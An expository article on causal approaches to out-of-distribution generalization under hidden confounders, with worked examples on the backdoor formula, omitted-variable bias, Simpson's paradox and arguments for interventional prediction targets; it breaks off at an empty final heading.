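# Deconfounded learning for out-of-distribution generalization: hidden context variables, causal adjustment and causal regularization

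## Background: learned predictors, shifting data and causal diagrams

Deconfounded learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to build predictors that stay accurate on data from a distribution other than the training distribution. This is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. A predictor is a function, fitted to past examples, that takes an input X (a chest X-ray, a household's survey answers) and returns a guess about a label Y (whether the patient has pneumonia, whether the household receives food stamps). In many data sets, a third variable, such as the season, the hospital or the data source, influences both X and Y, and often nobody has recorded it. Such a variable is called a hidden context, written C. Because C is a common cause of X and Y, it is also a confounder, and the field is named for the attempt to undo its influence.

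The field draws on statistical learning theory, which describes what a fitted predictor converges to, and causal inference, which describes how a data distribution changes when someone alters part of the process that generates it.

### Ordinary training and its target

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the learning problem with three components: a source of inputs x, drawn independently from a distribution P(x); a "supervisor" that returns a label y for each x according to P(y|x); and a learning machine that can implement some set of functions f. A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures how far a prediction falls from the label. The best f is the one with the lowest expected loss over P(x, y). Nobody knows P(x, y), however, so Vapnik's principle puts the average loss on the n training examples in its place:

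(1/n) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i))

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training, chooses the f that makes this average smallest. Least-squares regression and maximum likelihood are both instances of it. Vapnik took P(x) and P(y|x) to be "fixed but unknown". The word "fixed" is important because, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, the theorems that connect low training loss to low loss on new examples hold only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

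For two common losses it is easy to work out where ordinary training ends up. Take a yes-or-no label and look only at the cases that share one input value x. Suppose that a fraction q of them have Y = 1, and that the predictor outputs the number p for all of them. Their average squared loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the loss is lowest at p = q, which is P(Y=1|X=x). Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the label that occurred. Its average, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such scores strictly proper, meaning that predicting the true distribution gives a better expected score than predicting any other. A count of misclassifications is not strictly proper, since every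 p on the correct side of one half gives the same expected count.

The term (p − q)² also measures how much missing the target increases the loss. *Conditional Probability Tree Estimation Analysis and Algorithms* (2009) relies on the identity that the squared loss exceeds its minimum by the mean squared distance between the estimated and true conditional probabilities. Only a model flexible enough to represent P(Y|X) can reach this minimum, and *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) explicitly assumes that flexibility. A less flexible model only approximates P(Y|X), most closely where training inputs are common.

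Given enough data and a flexible model, ordinary training converges on P(Y|X) in the training data. This holds regardless of why X and Y are associated.

### Environments and two kinds of shift

An environment, or domain, is a setting from which data come, such as one hospital or one year. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting which households receive food stamps in different US states. Eligibility rules differ between states, and the data distribution differs with them. Ordinary training pools the examples from all training environments, so the model learns to estimate P(Y|X) for the pooled data, which may not equal P(Y|X) in any one state.

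A distribution shift is a change in P(X, Y) between environments. The joint distribution factorizes as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y), and each factorization gives a simple special case in which one factor changes and the other stays the same.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where the distributions of altitude differ but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. P(Y|X) is still the correct target for training. Errors arise because the model has seen few examples in the regions that have become common, or because it used its limited flexibility to fit other regions. To correct for this, Shimodaira (2000)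 proposed weighting each training example by the ratio of the new density of its input to the old one.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. By January the same predictor flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but P(Y|X) has changed. Suppose the true rate has risen from 0.1% to 5%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given any particular X-ray rise about 53-fold, so if an image indicated a 10% probability of pneumonia in August, the probability for the same image in January is about 85%. This correction requires knowing the new P(Y) but no retraining, and Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new P(Y) from unlabelled data.

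Reddy and colleagues count any change in P(X) as covariate shift, even if P(Y|X) also changes. Lipton and colleagues require P(Y|X) to stay the same, and Shimodaira's weights are justified only under this stricter definition.

Which of the two shifts to expect depends on the causal direction between input and label. Lipton and colleagues credit Schölkopf and co-workers with observing in 2012 that covariate shift fits problems in which the input causes the label, as altitude causes temperature, and label shift fits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. A hidden context that influences both X and Y fits neither description, and reasoning about it requires a notation for causes. Reddy and colleagues point out that a change in the context's distribution can alter P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) at once.

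### Structural causal models and their diagrams

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, opens with a farming problem. Farmers treat soil with fumigants to control eelworms, a pest of oats, and an investigator wants to know what the fumigants do to the yield. The farmers insist on deciding for themselves which plots to treat. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured and which is strongly correlated with this year's. Reduced to three variables, with C for last year's eelworms, X for fumigation and Y for the yield, the situation is:

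C := f_C(N_C)

X := f_X(C, N_X)

Y := f_Y(X, C, N_Y)

This is a structural causal model, a list of assignments that each compute one variable from its direct causes and a noise term N, which stands for everything left out. The sign := marks the direction of causation, from the right side to the left. Fumigation helps determine the yield, and rearranging the third line to put X on the left would not make the yield a cause of fumigation.

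The diagram of the model has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, here C → X, C → Y and X → Y. An arrow means that a direct influence is possible, though its size may be zero. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, as Pearl (2009) emphasizes in *Causal inference in statistics*, because it means that there is no direct influence. We also make the standard assumptions that the arrows form no cycles and that the noise terms are independent of one another. If an omitted factor, such as a hidden context, influences two variables, their noise terms are not independent, and the factor has to be added to the diagram as a variable even though nobody measured it.

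Under these assumptions the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(c, x, y) = P(c) P(x|c) P(y|x, c)

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen treat each factor as a separate mechanism and assume that a change to one leaves the others unchanged.

Larger diagrams are built from three basic patterns, in each of which a middle variable M connects A and B. For each pattern, we need to know whether A and B are associated before and after conditioning on M, which means looking only at cases with the same value of M.

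| Pattern | Diagram | All cases together | Cases with the same M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → M → B | associated | independent |
| Fork | A ← M → B | associated | independent |
| Collider | A → M ← B | independent | associated |

If fumigants affected oat yield only by killing eelworms, then fumigation, surviving eelworms and yield would form a chain. Among plots with the same number of surviving eelworms, knowing the fumigation treatment would not help predict the yield. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the fork with the correlation across countries between chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes per head. Neither plausibly causes the other, but economic conditions may influence both. If those conditions were the only link, the correlation would disappear among countries with the same conditions.

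A collider works the opposite way, since conditioning on a common effect can make two unrelated causes dependent. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses are independent, and whether there is at least one tail depends on both. If we keep only the pairs with at least one tail, the second coin must be tails when the first is heads, but is tails only half the time when the first is tails. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider also makes the causes dependent, though usually more weakly.

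Chains and forks have identical rows in the table, so a test of independence cannot tell one from the other, however large the sample.

A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or if it contains a collider and S includes neither that collider nor any of its descendants. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following the arrows. When S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S.

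### The do-operator and the backdoor formula

Observing that X has the value x differs from setting X to x. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. One gene influences the trait, while the other only shares a cause with it. The measured activity of either gene predicts the trait equally well, but only knocking out the first changes the trait.

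The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves every other assignment unchanged. In the diagram, this removes all arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. The distribution of Y in the altered model is the interventional distribution, P(Y|do(X)). A randomized experiment measures the same distribution, because X's usual causes no longer affect it when its value is assigned at random.

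In the farming model the deleted assignment corresponds to the factor P(x|c). Striking it from the joint distribution leaves

P(c, y | do(x)) = P(c) P(y|x, c)

and summing over the contexts gives the backdoor formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) **P(c)**

For comparison, the ordinary conditional probability, the target of ordinary training, expands by the rules of probability alone into

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) **P(c|x)**

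Both formulas average the probability of y given x within each context, but they use different weights. The backdoor formula weights each context by how common it is overall, and the ordinary formula by how common it is among cases with input x. By Bayes' rule, P(c|x) equals P(c) multiplied by P(x|c)/P(x), so the ordinary formula gives more weight to contexts where x is more likely than it is overall. If farmers mostly fumigate infested plots, the ordinary average for fumigated plots gives the yields of infested plots more weight than the backdoor formula does. The two formulas agree when C has no influence on X, since then P(c|x) = P(c), and also when C makes no difference to Y once X is fixed, since then the probability of y given x is the same in every context.

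The name "backdoor" dates from 1993, and Pearl's 1995 paper explains the metaphor. A backdoor path from X to Y begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← C → Y, and so enters X from behind. Pearl's 2009 survey gives the intuition that backdoor paths carry spurious association while paths directed from X to Y carry causal association, so blocking the backdoor paths and leaving the directed paths open isolates the effect of X on Y.

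The formula is valid on two conditions. The first is Pearl's backdoor criterion: C must block every backdoor path from X to Y, and C must not be a descendant of X. A context that influences X cannot be its descendant, because the diagram has no cycles, but other variables that an analyst might adjust for can be. In early 2020, the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China within every age group but higher in Italy overall, because the people with confirmed cases in Italy were older. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen regard age as a step on the causal path from country to fatality, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect of country. The same kind of reversal occurs in a well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments, but there stone size is a confounder and adjustment is necessary. An analyst therefore needs the causal diagram, as well as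 the figures, to decide whether to adjust.

Adjusting for everything recorded before X took its value is also unsafe, because some of those variables are colliders on a backdoor path, and conditioning on a collider opens a path that was blocked.

The second condition, positivity (also called overlap), is that every input value must occur in every context, so that P(x|c) > 0 whenever P(c) > 0. If farmers fumigate every infested plot, there are no untreated infested plots, and no amount of further data from the same farmers would show what such plots yield. The backdoor formula for untreated plots still includes this unknown yield, weighted by P(c), the overall share of infested plots. Ordinary prediction avoids this problem because it uses the weight P(c|x), which is zero for untreated infested plots.

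Even when both conditions hold, computing the sum requires data on C. If C is hidden, the data contain only X and Y, which is not enough to estimate P(y|x, c) or P(c).

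## How a hidden context biases a predictor

### Ice cream and beach T-shirts

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction* (Yang, Wu et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a shop's recommender system. In summer people buy both ice cream and beach T-shirts, so a model fitted to the sales records learns to recommend a T-shirt to anyone who buys ice cream. This is a poor recommendation in winter, when someone who buys ice cream is probably just fond of desserts.

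Yang and colleagues attach no probabilities to the story, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let C be 1 in summer and 0 in winter, X be 1 if a customer buys ice cream, and Y be 1 if the customer buys a beach T-shirt:

P(C=1) = 0.5

P(X=1|C=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1|C=0) = 0.1

P(Y=1|X, C) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6C

In the original story there is no obvious causal relation between the two purchases. Here ice cream has a small effect, raising the probability of a T-shirt by 0.2 in either season (perhaps the ice-cream counter stands beside the T-shirt rack), so the example contains both a genuine effect and a spurious association. Among 1,000 customers, the expected numbers are:

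| Season and purchase | Customers | T-shirts bought | T-shirt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, ice cream | 450 | 405 | 0.9 |
| Summer, no ice cream | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
| Winter, ice cream | 50 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Winter, no ice cream | 450 | 45 | 0.1 |

The shop does not record the season. In its records, 420 of the 500 ice-cream buyers bought a T-shirt, as did 80 of the 500 other customers. Ordinary training therefore converges on P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.84 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.16.

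Suppose the shop intervenes and hands every customer an ice cream, whatever the season. The backdoor formula weights the seasons equally and gives P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the shop withholds ice cream from everyone, the result is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The effect of ice cream is therefore 0.2, but the difference between the two learned predictions is 0.68. The other 0.48 arises because buying ice cream also indicates the season. Summer customers make up 90% of buyers but only 10% of non-buyers.

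Both pairs of numbers are calculated correctly. The values 0.84 and 0.16 hold for new customers of the same shop over the same mix of seasons, and which pair predicts better elsewhere depends on what has changed. Yang and colleagues explain that training selects the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from particular contexts, so those contexts influence the parameters and, through them, every later prediction. The prediction for a winter customer therefore depends on how many summer customers were in the training set.

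### Omitted-variable bias

For linear models, a short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let the best linear prediction of Y from both X and C be

Y = α + βX + γC + ε

where the error ε is uncorrelated with X and with C. An analyst who lacks C can only regress Y on X. To find the slope that results, write C in terms of its own best linear prediction from X:

C = δ₀ + δX + V, with δ = Cov(X, C)/Var(X)

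Here V is uncorrelated with X. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (α + γδ₀) + (β + γδ)X + (γV + ε)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so this is the regression of Y on X alone. Its slope is β + γδ, where γδ is the omitted-variable bias. In the shop, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.6. Summer customers make up 90% of the people who buy ice cream and 10% of those who do not, so δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the slope is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, as before. Regressing C on X is legitimate even though C influences X and not the reverse, because δ describes only an association.

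The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the formula for least-squares fits using linear algebra alone, so it holds exactly in every sample, whatever process generated the data. Causal assumptions are needed only to interpret β as the effect of X. The bias disappears if γ or δ is zero. These are the linear counterparts of the two cases in which the backdoor formula and the ordinary formula agree. If the analyst also adjusts for recorded variables, δ measures only the difference in C that remains after that adjustment. In the shop example, adjusting for daily temperature would remove much of the bias.

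Because nobody has measured C, its unit is arbitrary, and it is hard to judge whether a particular γ or δ would be large. The textbook also gives a version in terms of shares of variance, based on work by Cinelli and Hazlett. With no other covariates, it reads

(γδ)² = R²(Y,C given X) × R²(X,C)/(1 − R²(X,C)) × Var(Y after removing X)/Var(X)

where R²(X,C) is the share of the variance of X that C explains, and R²(Y,C given X) is the share that C explains of the variance in Y left over by X. In the shop these shares are 64% and about 24%, and the product is 0.241 × 0.64/0.36 × 0.1344/0.25 ≈ 0.23, the square of 0.48. An analyst can compute the last factor from the sales records, and then ask how strong a hidden context would have to be to produce the entire slope.

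### Simpson's paradox

If γδ has the opposite sign to β and is larger in size, the pooled slope has the wrong sign. Suppose a second shop promotes ice cream in winter and mostly runs out of it in summer, so 90% of winter customers buy it but only 10% of summer customers do. Then δ is −0.8, and the pooled slope is 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28. Ice cream still raises the probability of buying a T-shirt by 0.2 in each season, but in the pooled records only 36% of ice-cream buyers buy a T-shirt, compared with 64% of other customers.

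This is Simpson's paradox, of which the Covid-19 fatality rates and the kidney-stone treatments were earlier examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains when such a reversal can happen. Each pooled rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, so it lies between them. For ice-cream buyers it lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and for other customers between 0.1 and 0.7. Either group can come out ahead, depending on the weights, only because these ranges overlap. A reversal also requires the season to be related to buying ice cream, because otherwise both averages use the same weights.

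According to the encyclopedia, simulations put the probability of a reversal in a randomly generated table below 3%, but it is doubtful how much this means for real data. Pooling can also distort a difference without reversing it. In the first shop, the pooled difference of 0.68 has the correct sign but is larger than the difference of 0.2 in every season. Statisticians call this pattern the amalgamation paradox, a wider category that also includes every reversal.

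Reddy and colleagues simulated data in which the label Y depends on X and on a hidden context C, whose mean differs between environments. Within every environment Y rises with X, but a linear regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. This happens because the means of C lie far apart, so differences between environments dominate the pooled slope. Grouping the data by environment is only a rough substitute for grouping them by context, because C also varies within an environment and that variation can bias the slope there too.

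### Context-mix shift and context-link shift

The probability of a T-shirt given the season and the ice-cream purchase, P(Y|X, C), is the same in both shops. P(Y|X) differs between the shops because, by the law of total probability, P(y|x) averages P(y|x, c) with the weights P(c|x), and these weights differ. Summer customers make up 90% of the ice-cream buyers in the first shop and 10% in the second.

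Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same law in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* to show that a predictor fitted in one environment will not in general be correct in another, even if the change of environment does not directly affect the context or the label. The weights depend on how common each context is and on how the context influences the input, and either can change.

A context-mix shift is a change in P(C). *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) calls it latent subgroup shift and gives the example of two hospitals that serve the same hidden subgroups of patients in different proportions. Within each subgroup, inputs and labels have the same joint distribution at both hospitals.

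A context-link shift is a change in P(X|C). For example, a new promotion might change who buys ice cream in winter. The joint distribution of X and Y within a context also changes, and only P(C) and P(Y|X, C) stay fixed. Yu and colleagues analyse this case, although their term "latent confounded shift" covers both kinds of shift.

The next table compares the training shop with three new environments. "Winter only" is a context-mix shift in which every customer comes in winter. "Winter promotion" is a context-link shift that raises the winter ice-cream rate to 0.9, the same as in summer. "Reversed seasons", also a context-link shift, is the second shop described above.

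| Quantity | Training | Winter only | Winter promotion | Reversed seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share buying ice cream | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share buying a T-shirt | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| T-shirt rate, ice-cream buyers | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| T-shirt rate, other customers | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Ice-cream rate, T-shirt buyers | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Ice-cream rate, other customers | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

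P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all change in the winter-only shop and in the winter promotion, so neither case is covariate shift, which keeps P(Y|X) fixed, or label shift, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed. Under the winter promotion, ice cream no longer indicates the season, and the ordinary conditional probabilities equal the interventional ones, 0.6 and 0.4. In the reversed shop, the relation between X and Y reverses but P(X) and P(Y) happen to stay at 0.5, so a manager who tracked only the sales of each product would not notice the change.

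Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error that remains after applying the standard corrections to a context-mix shift. This error can be large, as in the winter-only shop. A covariate-shift correction assumes that the probability of buying a T-shirt is still 0.84 for customers who buy ice cream and 0.16 for those who don't, when the true values are 0.30 and 0.10. A label-shift correction assumes that 84% of T-shirt buyers and 16% of other customers still buy ice cream, and uses the new ice-cream sales to estimate the new share of T-shirt buyers. But only 10% of winter customers buy ice cream, which is less than either rate, so the estimated share is negative. Even with the true T-shirt rate of 12%, the correction changes 0.84 and 0.16 to about 0.42 and 0.03.

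### Other sources of spurious association

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) warns against using "confounding" for every misleading association, because selection and reverse causation can produce them too. Chance can also produce misleading associations.

Selection creates an association between a feature and the label when the data include only cases that satisfy a condition that depends on both, called a collider. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a training set of films with at least 100 reviews each. If most romantic comedies attract that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating are associated in the training set, even if they are unrelated among all films. In the paper's example of confounding, book reviewers may be more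 cheerful than clothing reviewers, and so write more positive reviews and vote more reviews helpful. The product type is then a common cause of a review's sentiment and its helpfulness score.

In other cases the label causes the feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is good evidence of a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the drain will miss untreated patients.

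Chance associations are common in small samples with many features. A dataset might have 100 examples of each of two labels and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each present half the time regardless of the label. The difference in a feature's frequency between the two labels then has a standard error of about 0.07, so dozens of features will differ by more than 0.14. With 10,000 examples of each label, the standard error is 0.007, and nearly all the differences will be below 0.02.

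Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work out how confounding, selection and label-caused features differ in the independences they imply. Consider images of handwritten digits in which the shape determines the label and the colour is merely associated with it. The path rules for causal diagrams give the following relations between shape and colour, with S standing for inclusion in the data set:

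| Source of the association | Diagram | Shape and colour, all images | Shape and colour, same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | shape → label ← C → colour | independent | associated |
| Selection | shape → label → S ← colour | associated | independent |
| Label causes colour | shape → label → colour | associated | independent |

A penalty that forces a model to respect one of these patterns can therefore be wrong for data with another. An analyst cannot always tell from the data which source produced the pattern. Kaur and colleagues show that a series of independence tests can identify the source, given several environments and some strong assumptions. The tests fail if the environment is also associated with the genuine features, and identifying the source then requires knowing how the data arose.

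In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual explanation, a hidden common cause, is wrong for out-of-distribution generalization in general, and that a collider is responsible. In their diagram of the common-cause explanation, the image determines both shape and colour, and a hidden rule influences both colour and label. Colour is therefore a collider that blocks the path between shape and label (shape ← image → colour ← hidden rule → label). This leaves the relation between shape and label unconfounded, and they prove that the expected label given the shape is then the same in every environment. They trained an ordinary model on digits in which 90% of zeros were red and 90% of ones were green, and tested it on digits without this association. Accuracy fell sharply, although it exceeded 95% when the training and test distributions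 matched. They took this drop as evidence against the common cause. They propose instead that the label and the features jointly influence the representation that the network learns, and that conditioning on this representation opens a path between colour and label.

The experiment does not support that conclusion. The theorem concerns a predictor that uses shape alone, whereas a predictor trained in the ordinary way also uses colour. The expected label given both shape and colour does depend on the hidden rule, so a common cause would produce the same drop in accuracy. Qin and colleagues also introduced the biased digits as an illustration of a common cause, with a hidden rule that pairs colours with labels, so the model's failure on them can hardly show that there was no common cause. In addition, the label influences the representation only during training, and the trained network computes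 the representation of a new image from the image alone. The collider explanation is sound where data collection depends on both the feature and the label, as in the film example.

### Cows, scanners and review sites

Photographs of cows usually show grass, so an image classifier may rely on the grass to recognize them. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) argues that such backgrounds do not cause the label, so if neither chance nor a common effect explains the association, a hidden common cause must. The location of the photograph is an obvious candidate, because a pasture supplies both the grass and the cow. But photographers and the compilers of data sets choose which pictures to keep, and this selection could also produce the association and is hard to rule out. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) draws the hidden variable as a common cause but then describes it as mainly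 sample selection bias. Taking photographs at random places and times would help separate the two explanations, because any association that remained could not be due to the choice of pictures.

If a picture shows the animal clearly, knowing the location adds no information about the label. P(Y|X, C) then equals P(Y|X), and the target of ordinary training is correct. If a classifier still fails on cows at the beach, it is because such pictures were rare in training and grass was easier to detect than the shape of a cow, which is a covariate-shift problem. The kind of bias in the ice-cream example arises only when a picture is too blurred or distant to identify the animal, so that knowing the location would still help.

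The visual cue a hospital scanner leaves in an image can be associated with the diagnosis for several reasons. If one hospital has both an older scanner and sicker patients, the hospital is a common cause of the image's appearance and the diagnosis. If staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, the disease influences the choice of scanner, so the label causes the feature. If an archive keeps every image from its new machine but only the abnormal ones from its old machine, the association comes from selection. In the common-cause case, changing the share of patients from each hospital is a context-mix shift, and replacing one hospital's scanner is a context-link shift.

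Yu and colleagues' example is a sentiment classifier that treats "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review and fails when Amazon reviews become mostly negative. This fits a context-link shift if the context is an earlier cause, such as how satisfied customers are with a product. Satisfaction influences the rating and may also influence where people post. If satisfied customers move from Amazon to another site, P(X|C) changes and P(Y|X, C) can stay the same. If instead whoever compiled the data took praise from one site and complaints from another, the cause is selection. If the site itself is treated as the context, the example fits neither a context-mix shift nor a context-link shift, because the probability of a positive label given both the text and the site would have changed for texts whose sentiment is unclear.

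### Why more data does not remove the bias

The bias of 0.48 in the ice-cream example comes from the probabilities and does not depend on the sample size. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the omitted-variable formula for whole populations as well as for samples. With 100 ice-cream buyers, the estimated T-shirt rate has a standard error of about 0.037 around 0.84. With 10,000 buyers from the same shop, the standard error falls to 0.0037, but the estimate is still centered around 0.84, no closer to the interventional value of 0.6. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also find that the error after a context-mix shift persists regardless of the amount of training data.

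*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) gives the underlying reason. Independent draws from a process provide information about the joint distribution of X and Y, but this distribution does not include the causal properties of the process, so even infinitely many examples cannot reveal them. For example, a second shop could have exactly the same distribution of sales records as the original even if the season had no influence on either purchase. Half its customers would buy ice cream, and this alone would raise the probability of buying a T-shirt from 0.16 to 0.84. The effect of ice cream would then be 0.68 instead of 0.2. According to the paper, knowledge of a particular task can sometimes narrow down the possible processes. A different kind of data, such as the date of each purchase, can also help. An analyst could then compare customers within a season, and the difference in T-shirt rates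 would be 0.2 in the original shop and 0.68 in the second.

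## Is the effect of intervening on the input the right thing to predict?

Even if the shop could learn how ice cream affects T-shirt sales, that effect would not necessarily be the right thing to predict. The shop must choose between two predictors. The ordinary predictor gives ice-cream buyers a 0.84 probability of buying a T-shirt and other customers 0.16, while the interventional predictor gives ice-cream buyers 0.6 and other customers 0.4.

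### The argument for the interventional target

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, make the case for image classifiers. In their example, a classifier learns from photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water, and then has to recognize waterbirds on land. Stated for a hidden context, the argument has four premises:

1. P(Y|X, C) is the same in every environment.
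2. P(C) is the same in every environment.
3. Only the link from context to input, P(X|C), changes.
4. The analyst knows nothing about the new link.

The backdoor formula, Σ_c P(y|x, c)P(c), depends only on P(Y|X, C) and P(C), so P(Y|do(X)) stays the same if only the link changes. *External Validity* (2015) states more generally that when two populations differ only in the mechanism that sets X, the effect of X on Y carries over without recalibration. P(Y|X) does not carry over, because it weights P(y|x, c) by P(c|x), which depends on the link.

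Mao and colleagues conclude that P(Y|do(X)) can serve as a surrogate for the new environment's P(Y|X). Invariance alone does not justify this, since a constant prediction of 0.5 is also the same in every environment. The best prediction in a new environment is still that environment's own P(Y|X), which may be far from P(Y|do(X)). The justification therefore has to be that the analyst doesn't know the new link, and there are two arguments that this is enough.

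### The maximum-entropy defence

Yu and colleagues don't know the weights P(c|x) in the new environment, so they choose the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, among those consistent with the known P(C). Learning X cannot increase the average uncertainty about C, and leaves it unchanged only if X and C are independent. The maximum is therefore P(c|x) = P(c), which turns the ordinary formula into the backdoor formula. In the shop, the uncertainty about a random customer's season is one bit. Knowing whether the customer bought ice cream lowers it to 0.47 bits in the training records, but leaves it at one bit under the maximum-entropy distribution.

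Yu and colleagues prefer this default to minimizing the worst loss over links close to the training link. They argue that closeness is hard to define when the context is unmeasured, and that a worst-case predictor may be too cautious when the new link resembles the old one. Their default may also be too cautious in that case, because it assumes independence however little the link has changed.

Maximum entropy does have a worst-case justification. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* analyses a game in which a forecaster announces a distribution for a variable and incurs the log loss when its value appears. The maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss. But this result concerns the variable being forecast, which here is the label, and Yu and colleagues maximize the entropy of the context. In the shop, if a third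 of summer customers and two thirds of winter customers bought ice cream, half of the buyers and half of the non-buyers would buy a T-shirt. Maximizing the entropy of the label therefore gives 0.5 for everyone, instead of the 0.6 and 0.4 that come from maximizing the entropy of the context.

Maximum entropy can also give different answers depending on whether one starts with the cause or the effect. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, describes a device with three entrances for a ball. The first entrance can lead to two exits, and the other two entrances both lead to a third. Treating the four possible routes as equally likely gives the first entrance a probability of one half, only because more can happen after it. Janzing instead spreads probability evenly over the causes, and then over the effects of each cause, so every entrance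 gets one third.

If the manager knows nothing about the link between season and purchases, the order makes no difference, because both orders make purchases independent of the season. But suppose the manager learns that a new shop sells no ice cream in winter. Maximizing the uncertainty about the season given the purchase then implies that the shop sells none in summer either, because every sale would reveal the season. Under Janzing's order, half the summer customers buy ice cream, which is more sensible, and a purchase is certain evidence of summer. The maximum-entropy argument for P(Y|do(X)) therefore depends on knowing almost nothing about the link.

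### The worst-case defence

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, look for a subset of the inputs such that the label's conditional distribution given that subset is the same in every environment. They prove that the best predictor based on this subset alone minimizes the largest expected squared error over all environments that preserve this conditional distribution. Intuitively, relying on any other input is risky because at least one of these environments makes it misleading. The label's direct causes form such a subset if they produce the label in the same way in every environment and no hidden variable confounds them with the label.

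Training data can show that a subset has been stable so far, but we have to assume that it will stay stable in the next environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that no nontrivial claim about unseen environments is possible without such an assumption. A hidden context breaks the assumption even for direct causes. In the shop, buying ice cream directly causes T-shirt purchases, yet the share of ice-cream buyers who also buy a T-shirt falls from 0.84 to 0.36 when the seasons reverse.

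Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the defence to hidden contexts. In their model,

Y = f(X) + ξ

where ξ has mean zero and depends on the context and on noise, but not on X. The causal function f(x) is then the mean of Y under do(X = x). Environments may differ in how X arises, but not in f, the distribution of the context or the noise in Y. The expected squared error of any predictor g is

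E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

Choosing g = f leaves only E[ξ²], which is the same in every environment. In an environment where X is independent of the context, the last term is zero for every g, and no predictor can have an error below E[ξ²]. So f has the smallest worst-case error if the possible environments include at least one of this kind.

For linear predictors, Christiansen and colleagues give an alternative condition, which is that the interventions make X vary without limit in every direction. Under weaker interventions, another predictor may have a smaller worst-case error than f. They also prove that a predictor chosen for one set of interventions can do worse than f if the actual interventions fall outside that set.

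The theorem doesn't apply to the shop because the shop's label is binary. The variance of a binary label depends on its probability, so the error term depends on X. As the link varies, the interventional predictor's expected squared error ranges from 0.18 to 0.30. A constant prediction of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25, so its worst-case error is lower.

The interventional predictor does perform best if the criterion is the largest excess error, where the excess error is the expected squared error minus the lowest achievable in the same environment. Its largest excess over all links is 0.09, and every other predictor's is larger. In one extreme shop, all summer customers and no winter customers buy ice cream, and in another the reverse holds. The interventional predictions lie halfway between the correct predictions for these two shops, so changing them increases the error in at least one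 shop.

### Three new environments

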